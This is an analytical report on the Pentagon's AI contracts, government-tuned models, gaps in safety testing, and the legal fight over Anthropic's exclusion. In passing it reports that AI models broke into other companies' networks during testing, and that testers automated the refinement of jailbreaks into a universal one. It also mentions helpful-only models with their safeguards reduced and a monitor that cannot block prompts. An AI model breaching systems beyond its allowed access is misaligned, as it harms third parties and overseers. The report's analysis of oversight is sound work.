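In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini in classified settings. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Google would adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. According to 9to5Google, the clause also covers filters, and Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for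 autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but the Pentagon may not feel bound by this statement of principle if it can have the filters changed.

In defending its own agreement, OpenAI (2026) claimed that other labs had "reduced or removed" their guardrails. The claim deserves some caution because it is about OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic's account of Claude Gov supports "reduced" but not "removed".

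### A model for less than a dollar

Civilian agencies could get models almost free. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, negotiates for the whole government as a single customer through its OneGov program. In 2025 OpenAI offered its business product, ChatGPT Enterprise, to the executive branch at $1 for the first year. Anthropic matched the price and included Congress and the courts in its offer, according to TechRound.

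In August, GSA (2025) announced a lower price for Google's Gemini for Government, $0.47 per agency, so large and small agencies would pay the same. Google Cloud presented the product as a platform that bundles search, image and video generation, the research tool NotebookLM and ready-made AI agents, rather than as a special model.

At that price a hundred agencies would bring Google $47, so the labs are most likely hoping for future sales. OpenAI's price was for one year. GSA said that Google's offer was valid through 2026, while *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov*, a page by the reseller Carahsoft, gives 30 September 2026, the last day of the government's fiscal year. When GSA (2025) announced a similar agreement for xAI's Grok, it mentioned an "upgrade path" to enterprise subscriptions with more features, higher usage limits and clearance for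 more sensitive data. xAI also promised to train federal staff.

By the time a discount ends, employees may have built their own assistants and routines around one product, so leaving it takes effort. When the Pentagon decided to drop Claude in 2026, it told Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months.

The labs also gain customers across the government that oversees them. Gemini for Government was open to all federal agencies, including the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. A department that has come to rely on a product has a larger interest in the product's reputation than a 47-cent price suggests, though the purchase itself is unlikely to lead anyone to soften an evaluation.

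The government can end its relationship with an AI lab quickly. After President Trump told agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, GSA terminated the company's OneGov contract. The contract was worth almost no money, but through it Anthropic had offered its technology to all three branches of government.

### What Pentagon staff could use by late 2026

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Gemini for Government as its only model. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, whose supplier is now called Starshield AI, were added on 31 August 2026. By then the service had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Claude was not included because Anthropic would not drop two of its restrictions.

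Most of the work on GenAI.mil is mundane. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* lists customizable workspaces and reusable "playbooks" among Grok's features, and OpenAI suggested that logistics staff might use ChatGPT Mil to reconcile supply records. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they did not want to use the service's models for combat, and OpenAI added that ChatGPT needs too much computing power and connectivity for combat use. However, the phrase "all lawful uses" permits much more than the officials say they intend.

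### The testing gap

When a lab releases a major public model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on its tests and their results. Anthropic also posts summaries. According to one summary, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5.

The labs' announcements of government versions contain much less. Anthropic wrote that Claude Gov had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, but it gave no results. It also did not name the public models it had based Claude Gov on, so readers cannot tell from the announcement which system card is closest. OpenAI mentioned safeguards but no evaluation when it announced its version for GenAI.mil. When it announced OpenAI for Government, it did not explain how it would test custom models. xAI's announcement covers neither safety testing nor limits on use.

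The tests may well exist, since a lab has its own reasons to check a model before giving it to an army. Some results may have to stay secret, because a list of what a model will do for a spy agency reveals something about the agency's work.

Even if evaluators give the public and government models the same tests, the results can be hard to interpret. Suppose the public model refuses 95 of 100 questions about weapons and the government version refuses 60. The new training may have damaged the safeguards, or the model may be doing what the customer wanted. To find out, someone has to read the questions that only the government version answered and decide which of them a cleared analyst should be able to ask. In its statement about testing, Anthropic gave neither the score nor the standard for passing.

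Training that changes one kind of refusal can also change others, because the model generalizes from its training examples, sometimes further than developers intended. A model that has learned to translate the militia's letter about explosives may also be more likely to explain how to make them. An evaluator would have to test for that separately.

Government versions arguably need less testing of some kinds, because their users are identified employees, often with security clearances, so a stranger looking for a weapon recipe is a smaller threat. Other failures matter more, such as an invented detail in an intelligence summary that could send soldiers to the wrong house, or an official using a compliant model for unauthorized surveillance. A government version therefore needs somewhat different tests, and good results for the public model can't replace them.

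Security approval doesn't establish which requests a model will refuse. Impact Level 5 concerns how a system stores and processes data. The NSA's search for ways a model could escape is closer to safety testing, but it doesn't establish this either, and Nextgov reported only the procedure and no results.

CAISI could establish that, since its 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments. But its original agreements promised access to "major new models", and a retrained version of an existing model may not count as one. Also, if Google's reported terms let the government have the filters adjusted after an evaluation, the results describe only the settings in force on the day of the test.

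### Test versions and working versions

A government version that refuses less and a model that a lab lends to evaluators can both start from the same public model. In both cases, the lab has reduced the safeguards by training the model differently or removing filters. The "helpful-only" models that Anthropic lent to evaluators go further than Claude Gov, which Anthropic describes as refusing less in the areas its customers need.

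An intelligence analyst keeps a model's answer and acts on it, whereas an evaluator asks for a weapon design only to find out whether the model can supply one. Evaluators also tell the lab what they learn about its safeguards. In their work with Anthropic, for example, government testers built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and the company used the result to improve its defenses.

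The terms also differ, because labs waive their rules so that evaluators may attack a model, whereas a government customer's contract sets out what the customer may do. Evaluators do most of their work around a release, although CAISI keeps its access afterwards. An operational model stays in service for as long as the contract lasts and has far more users, though the lab may learn less from them. OpenAI, for instance, keeps data from GenAI.mil inside the government's environment and does not train its public models on it.

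Critics worry that a model version supplied for testing could end up in operational use. According to the labs, the two kinds of model have separate origins. Anthropic said it built Claude Gov based on feedback from its government customers. OpenAI promised not to supply the Pentagon with models that lack safety training, which would exclude something like a helpful-only model. Neither company described an evaluation copy passing into operational use, but their accounts can't rule it out, since most lab staff can't see into a classified network.

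Knowledge from safety tests could reach the Pentagon more easily than the tested model itself. The NSA belongs to the taskforce that helps CAISI with its tests, and it also checks models for GenAI.mil. Its staff could learn from an evaluation what a model can do without refusals, and the Pentagon could then ask the lab for a version that refuses less, without anyone misusing a test copy. Google has reportedly already promised to adjust its filters, which would cover part of such a request.

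## What the 2025 defense contracts require

Google's reported promise to adjust its filters followed from a contract it signed in the summer of 2025 with CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed similar contracts. OpenAI's came first, on 16 June. *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), the Department of Defense's list of that day's purchases, describes it in one paragraph. OpenAI was to build prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" roughly means administration.

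The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) followed with three nearly identical notices for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase is presumably the entity xAI used for the contract, because CDAO (2025) named Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as the four winners that day.

CDAO wanted the labs to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI agents do some of the military's work. An agent might detect a shortage of spare parts, order more and reschedule the trucks. When OpenAI won its award, Breaking Defense (2025) described such agents as assistants for mundane tasks. Doug Matty, then CDAO's chief, described wider plans that included warfighting and intelligence as well as business systems.

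CDAO said the awards were also meant to help the companies understand what national security agencies need. That purpose explains why so much of the paperwork is about exchanging information and advice.

### The ceiling and the money

The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million on each contract, but on the day of each award it obligated, or legally committed, only $1,999,998. The four labs together could count on just under $8 million of a possible $800 million. They would get the rest only if CDAO exercised its options, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*.

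*HQ08832590012*, a record on the procurement data site HigherGov, shows total obligations to OpenAI of $1,999,999 at the end of March 2026, one dollar more than at the start of the contract. By then OpenAI had agreed to put its models on classified networks. The Pentagon may have been slow to pay for that work, or may have paid in ways this record doesn't cover.

US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks, separately obligated $3.5 million to OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov. This one-year agreement got little attention, but it committed more money than had been committed under the agreement worth up to $200 million.

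The official notices listed July 2026 as the expected completion date, after about a year of work. But Anthropic announced a two-year agreement, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* gives its end date as July 2027. OpenAI's agreement was originally due to end in June 2026, and the Pentagon later extended it by a year. Over two years, the ceiling averages about $100 million a year for each lab.

A high ceiling and a small first payment suit the Pentagon, because they give the lab a reason to please it long before it has spent much. A successful prototype can also lead to a larger sale without competition. For example, the list that announced OpenAI's award included a contract worth up to $96 million for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, to install and maintain wireless networks for the Navy's civilian mariners. The Navy didn't have to invite other bidders, because procurement rules make an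 exception for production work that follows a prototype built under an other transaction agreement. All four labs had agreements of that type.

### Software, advice and judgments about risk

The notices contain almost nothing about what the labs must do. The details come from contract documents The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The table sorts the main clauses by what the Pentagon gets from them.

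| Clause | What the lab provides | What the Pentagon is buying |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Its best models and tools built on them | Software |
| Refinement | Changes that fit models to military problems | Software |
| Information sharing | Comments on the Pentagon's AI strategy | Advice |
| Briefings | Model performance, likely uses, future trends | Advice, partly about risk |
| Tabletop exercises | Engineers and policy experts who play through scenarios | Advice, partly about risk |
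| Risk forecasting | Predictions about the dangers of coming models | Judgments about risk |
| Embedded engineers (OpenAI, 2026) | Staff who help military units use the system | Technical support |
| System oversight (OpenAI, 2026) | Redacted | Unknown |

Under all four contracts, the Pentagon and the labs share information with each other. The Pentagon may brief the labs on its missions and threats, and show them its plans for adopting AI. This makes sense because engineers are unlikely to build a good tool for tracking an army's fuel if they have never seen how an army does it.

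The Pentagon may also give the labs benchmark datasets, which are sets of questions or tasks used to score a model on military work. A lab can use them to find its model's weaknesses, but they are then no longer an independent test. If a lab has practiced on 1,000 questions about supply routes, the Pentagon can learn little from a high score on those questions about how the model will handle a new one. The Pentagon would have to withhold some questions to find that out, and it is unclear from the published passages whether it does.

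In return, the labs comment on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting frontier AI, so companies that sell AI are advising the Pentagon on how fast to adopt it. Their engineers may know better than anyone in government what the models can do, but a lab could lose sales by recommending that the Pentagon wait a year for more reliable models.

The labs also brief officials on how their models perform, how others use them, and where the technology is going. Google has the extra duties of leading several seminars on deploying AI responsibly and briefing the Pentagon, in classified and unclassified sessions, on how America's adversaries use AI. Google may well know more about this than the government does in some areas, because it can see how attackers misuse its products.

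These briefings make it harder to tell whether officials are turning access meant for safety testing to military use. CDAO belongs to the taskforce that helps CAISI test models, so it could in principle learn about an unreleased model there. But it has also paid for briefings on current models and future trends, from which it can legitimately learn much of the same information. Even if CDAO were well informed about an unreleased model, that wouldn't show that the testers had leaked.

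In a tabletop exercise, participants act out a crisis. They might suppose that a hostile state's AI agents have broken into a port's computers, and argue about who should shut the port down and when. Engineers and policy experts from all four labs take part. These exercises can uncover dangers nobody had thought of, though the labs' staff also help decide which dangers seem realistic.

The refinement clause that the labs signed covers intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who studies AI in war, argued that the last item casts doubt on the "red lines" that OpenAI and Anthropic later announced against certain uses, including autonomous weapons. But "autonomous systems" can also mean a supply drone or a program that patches computers, so the phrase alone doesn't establish that either lab had agreed to work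 on weapons that choose their own targets, though it is vague enough to include them.

### Labs as forecasters of their own risks

The clause most relevant to safety testing commits the labs to "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". Threat ideation means thinking of ways a model could fail or be misused. The aim, according to the contracts, is to avoid "strategic surprise". For example, a lab training a model that it expects to be far better than its current one at finding software flaws could warn the Pentagon several months before release. Officials would then have time to fix their own systems and prepare for enemies with a similar tool.

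Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says the labs have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She told The Intercept that their forecasts so far have had little evidence and have favored risks that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to humanity's existence. She also doubted that these companies were fit to help build guardrails, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. She prefers independent assessments.

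According to the contracts, the labs have advanced methods for forecasting risk and "a clear vision of the next wave" of the technology. The break-ins cast doubt on the first claim, but the second is hard to dispute. A developer sees early results while a model is still in training, knows how much computing power it will get, and decides what tools to connect to it. Outside evaluators usually have to wait for a version they can test, so a forecaster without the developer's information would mostly be guessing.

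Khlaaf's objection is strong even if the developer does know best, because a forecast of danger can double as a sales pitch. A lab that tells the Pentagon its next model will find flaws no human has found is warning about a capability, but the Pentagon would also like to own that capability. The same lab may be tempted to play down other risks, for example if they could delay a deployment. Because a lab can gain by erring in either direction, officials can't simply discount its claims and need some way to check them.

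She is less convincing about existential risk. Labs may indeed benefit from talk of machines powerful enough to threaten humanity, but researchers with no stake in any lab share the concern, so it isn't self-serving just because a lab raises it.

The sensible arrangement would be for an independent tester to compare the lab's forecasts about a model with the model itself once it exists. CAISI could do this because it gets models before release, and CDAO could pass it the forecasts through the taskforce they share. None of the passages that The Intercept published requires such a check, although the redacted parts might. Without one, the Pentagon can find out that a forecast was wrong only by using the model.

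The problem is wider than these four companies. *The Business of Military AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a New York law and policy institute, finds that industry leaders are gaining more influence over policy on buying, testing and overseeing technologies in which they have a financial stake. Under the 2025 contracts, the government pays the four companies for part of that influence.

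### Engineers with the troops

Later versions of the contracts list more things for the labs to deliver, but the descriptions are redacted on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The best documented change is a 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract that covers the use of its system on classified networks.

Under the amendment, OpenAI places engineers inside the military to help government employees set up and use the system. The engineers can work at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations in a region such as the Middle East or a field such as cyberwarfare. They can also work with the forces under those commands.

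In its account of the deal, OpenAI listed these engineers, along with safety researchers who hold security clearances, among the protections for its red lines. An engineer in the room may notice a misuse that no filter would catch, but the engineer's main job is to make the system work for the commander. An engineer who objected to how an officer was using it would be objecting to the person they had come to help, and could discuss the details only with colleagues who had the right clearance.

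The government also redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. OpenAI says it can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. If it can, the redacted section may explain how, but the public has only the company's description. The documents about Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but those companies may have agreed to oversight terms in their agreements for classified networks, which The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release.

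OpenAI has published some of the terms itself. In March 2026 it announced an added term that bars deliberate surveillance of people in the United States, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

This also matters for testing, because the NSA has had a role in judging the cyber abilities of new models since June 2026. Under these terms, the agency could test an OpenAI model but would have no right to use it in intelligence work, at least until it signed its own contract.

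OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI labs, cloud companies and its own policy and operations staff to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. The group would give the labs another way to advise their customer.

### The dispute over refusals

One document from the lawsuit, a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003, directly concerns the safeguards. It describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI was to test, evaluate and refine these models for the Pentagon. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that both sides signed a separate document on 6 February 2026, which records that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

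OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in their contract. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the document seemed to be an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

There are reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow at some point. The 27 February contract has a section with the same heading, but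 the government redacted all of its text.

Still, the explanation is plausible. Long negotiations produce many drafts, and an office that releases hundreds of pages can easily include the wrong file. OpenAI's denial was also unqualified, and a false denial would be risky because a court case might reveal the real contract. Only an unredacted copy of the final contract would show whether the explanation is true.

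More importantly, both sides accept that the Pentagon asked for this, and Evans himself said the department had proposed the language. The document is good evidence that a military buyer wanted fewer refusals, but it is no evidence that OpenAI supplied them. If OpenAI's account is right, the document also shows that a lab could reject such a term and keep its contract, whereas Anthropic, which refused that month to sign a follow-up deal without limits of its own, could not.

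The draft also leaves unclear how much the Pentagon was asking for, since it gives no number and doesn't specify which requests count. Khlaaf thought that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. It could mean something milder, such as a model that rarely refuses an intelligence analyst's ordinary work but still won't help design a virus. A limit of one refusal in a thousand would be harmless for translation requests but alarming if it applied to every request.

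The wording would have created a problem for testing in either case. OpenAI would have been testing its own product for a customer that defined the product partly by a low refusal rate, so even a sensible refusal could have counted as a defect.

### A hundred million dollars a year

A rough calculation suggests that the labs don't depend on money from these contracts, which would make it easier for them to turn down requests like this from the Pentagon. OpenAI reported annualized revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current pace) of $10 billion in June 2025, the month of its award. If the Pentagon spent up to the ceiling, the contract would bring in $100 million a year, or 1% of that revenue. The Pentagon had obligated about $2 million over two years, or 0.01% of that revenue per year.

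The ceiling is the same for all four labs, so it is a smaller share of revenue for the larger ones. Alphabet, Google's parent company, takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the contract is less than 0.1% of its revenue. Anthropic and xAI were smaller than OpenAI in 2025, so the ceiling was a larger share for them. It would be 2% of revenue for a lab that takes in $5 billion a year and 10% for one that takes in $1 billion.

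These shares are good evidence that a large lab could lose the contract without serious financial harm, but weaker evidence of how much it wants the Pentagon as a customer. A prototype can lead to bigger sales, as the Booz Allen case shows, and a company will often work hard for a small contract if it expects a large one to follow.

A lab's parent company may also have other government business at stake. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which launches satellites for the Pentagon, so a dispute over Grok could put far more than $100 million a year at risk. The calculation also assumes that everyone in a company has the same interests, but the Pentagon matters far more to the people who run a lab's government business than the 1% figure suggests.

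CDAO had its own reasons to want the labs' models to look like a success, whether or not the labs needed money. When OpenAI won its contract, Breaking Defense reported that the office had important posts vacant and that there were rumors it might be cut or merged. Managing a major contract would help it survive.

### Eight companies on classified networks

The 2025 contracts paid for prototypes. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced a larger set of agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks, and news reports differed on the number of companies involved. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) gave six in its headline and mentioned Google, whose deal was already known, separately in the text. Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) gave seven.

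The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The number caused confusion because the first version of the announcement listed seven and Oracle joined a few hours later, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains. Oracle (2026) confirmed its own agreement the same day. However, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalizing the details, so not all eight had signed complete contracts by then.

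The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which hold secret information, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon may deploy the companies' technology on these networks for "lawful operational use". It didn't announce when the models would be available or whether it was paying for them.

The list includes three of the four labs from 2025, but not Anthropic. One of the three, xAI, is now part of SpaceX. The other five companies supply a mix of chips, cloud computing and models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it had been irresponsible to rely on a single partner. More than 600 Google employees had asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. Google had given way to protesters in 2018, but this time it went ahead with the work.

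Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA, is the oddest choice. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that it had not yet released a model to the public, so independent researchers had no Reflection model to examine. In a letter to the defense secretary, Warren (2026) asked how the Pentagon had chosen the company and requested the full text of all eight agreements, with an explanation of any differences between them. She wrote that the Pentagon had given no details of the terms beyond the phrase about lawful use, despite earlier requests from Congress.

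Warren also asked how the Pentagon compares the accuracy of different companies' models before it picks one for a task. The May announcement gave only usage figures, such as the 1.3 million people who had tried GenAI.mil in its first five months. Those figures show that the service is popular but don't measure how often its models invent facts.

By September, the Pentagon was deploying frontier models tuned for military use and expected to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

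On 1 May, the Pentagon announced that technology from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would go onto classified networks. CAISI announced its testing agreements with the same three companies on 5 May. The Pentagon may have tested the models itself, but it announced the deals before the civilian testers had their agreements in place.

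## How a buyer can press a lab to drop its limits

Anthropic was absent from the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements because it had refused to lift two restrictions on military use of Claude. American defense and intelligence agencies had worked under those restrictions since 2024. In that time, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it the July 2025 contract. The defense secretary issued a new instruction on AI contracts in January 2026, and less than eight weeks later he declared the company a risk to national security.

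### From a clause to an ultimatum

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department, its contractors and its subcontractors "for all lawful uses". Such a clause lets the customer do anything legal, even if the lab's usage policy forbids it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and strike targets without a human decision.

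Anthropic had different reasons for its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Tests could support or refute that claim. His objection to surveillance was about what the government should be allowed to do, which tests cannot settle. He argued that AI makes things possible that Congress did not have in mind when it wrote the existing laws. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records, too many for its staff to read, and a model could assemble them into a profile of every citizen.

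On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract the department uses to buy AI services.

Anthropic had little technical ability to enforce the two prohibitions. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never have found out if an officer had broken the rules. Claude Gov's monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. The military's version of the usage policy was also already looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

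The Pentagon still had a practical complaint. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a meeting on 4 December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer a call. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

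Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he wanted the company to accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might take Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. These threats hardly fit together, because the designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while invoking the act implies that the government can't do without it.

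Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

### OpenAI's terms

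OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks within hours. In its account of the deal, it listed three red lines: no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two sound very much like the limits that Anthropic had just lost its business over.

The language in OpenAI's contract is weaker than the red lines. The military may use the system for all lawful purposes, but may not use it to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction adds little to rules that already bind the Pentagon, some of which the Pentagon writes itself. Anthropic's prohibition applied whether or not the law required human control.

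Directive 3000.09 is the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. Congress requires the secretary to report any change to it within 30 days and to submit a yearly report on the autonomous weapons the military has approved and deployed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Congress would therefore learn that the department had loosened the directive only after the change was made.

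OpenAI has more technical control because it runs its own safety filters, while Anthropic handed over a finished model and relied on the contract. OpenAI's filters might stop a forbidden request that Anthropic would never have known about. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI had just won the business, and too much of the contract is secret for outsiders to check whether he was right.

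### The cost of the label

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter about it the next day. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum Michael had written on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

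Lin found that the memorandum's main technical claim was wrong. Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed Claude model also doesn't receive updates like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it.

Anthropic could lose far more than its 2025 contract, which was worth at most about $100 million a year. It told the court that the designation and the related restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

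The estimate comes from Anthropic, which was suing and had a strong reason to show serious harm. Still, its customers' reactions show how the losses could spread. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. The Pentagon's leverage over a lab therefore depends much less on what it pays the lab than on how many other companies want to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

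### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws at once, and each sends legal challenges to a different court.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on military technology | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same, plus extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
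| What the government may do | Exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems | Bar the supplier from an agency's contracts, and from subcontracts for the agency's work |
| Where to challenge it | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Judge Lin struck it down on 27 August 2026 | The appeals court upheld it on 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

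Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk and that the designation was arbitrary. She also found that the government had skipped required steps and that its records did not describe the less intrusive measures it had considered. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors had no basis in the statute, which covers only certain sensitive systems. The government won on one main point, Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. Lin also said that the Pentagon may choose whatever AI supplier it likes.

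Her most serious finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memorandum had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

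Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. The argument over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

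The judges considered much the same incidents as Lin. One refusal she discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Lin saw this as a minor fault in a product that agencies otherwise praised, but Katsas thought such refusals were a reason to worry about a military operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that he called the prospect of models shutting down unexpectedly "deeply sobering".

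The court had to decide whether the 2018 law covers only suppliers that intend harm. Anthropic argued that Congress wrote it to deal with hostile states and other bad actors. The majority disagreed, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Katsas read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something, neither of which requires a bad motive. The majority considered what Anthropic does to Claude and treated its reasons as irrelevant.

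Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She used the same methods of interpretation, along with the history of the law, and concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She also pointed out that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department finds unreasonable would count as manipulating its own product. For example, if a company licenses mapping software for 500 computers and the software won't run on the 501st, the company is "declining to allow" a use, but it does so openly and under a contract the government signed.

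The majority could answer that the secretary must still find that the exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are unavailable, so few license disputes would qualify. But this requirement is a real protection only if courts examine those findings closely, and the majority thought national security judgments call for more deference. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Henderson's reading fits the statute better, because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. But "any person" is plainly broader than "an adversary", so Katsas has an argument that would not have worked under section 3252.

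Both rulings can stand as far as the two statutes go, because a company can meet one statute's definition without meeting the other's. Neither court has authority over the other. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but those contractors can use Claude for other customers, and civilian agencies can use it too.

On the Constitution, however, the judges disagree. Katsas found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Lin found retaliation and inadequate notice. The timing gives each of them some support. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted the clause, which suggests that the clause was his concern. But newspapers had been reporting the dispute since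 January, and Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the records from before the dispute became public.

The government's lawyers said they feared that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a model before delivering it. Lin also noticed that signing the clause would not have removed that danger, so it is hard to see why a signature would have satisfied Hegseth. One possible answer is that a company bound to support all lawful uses would breach its contract if its model refused one. That would give the Pentagon a remedy afterward, but it would not help much during an operation.

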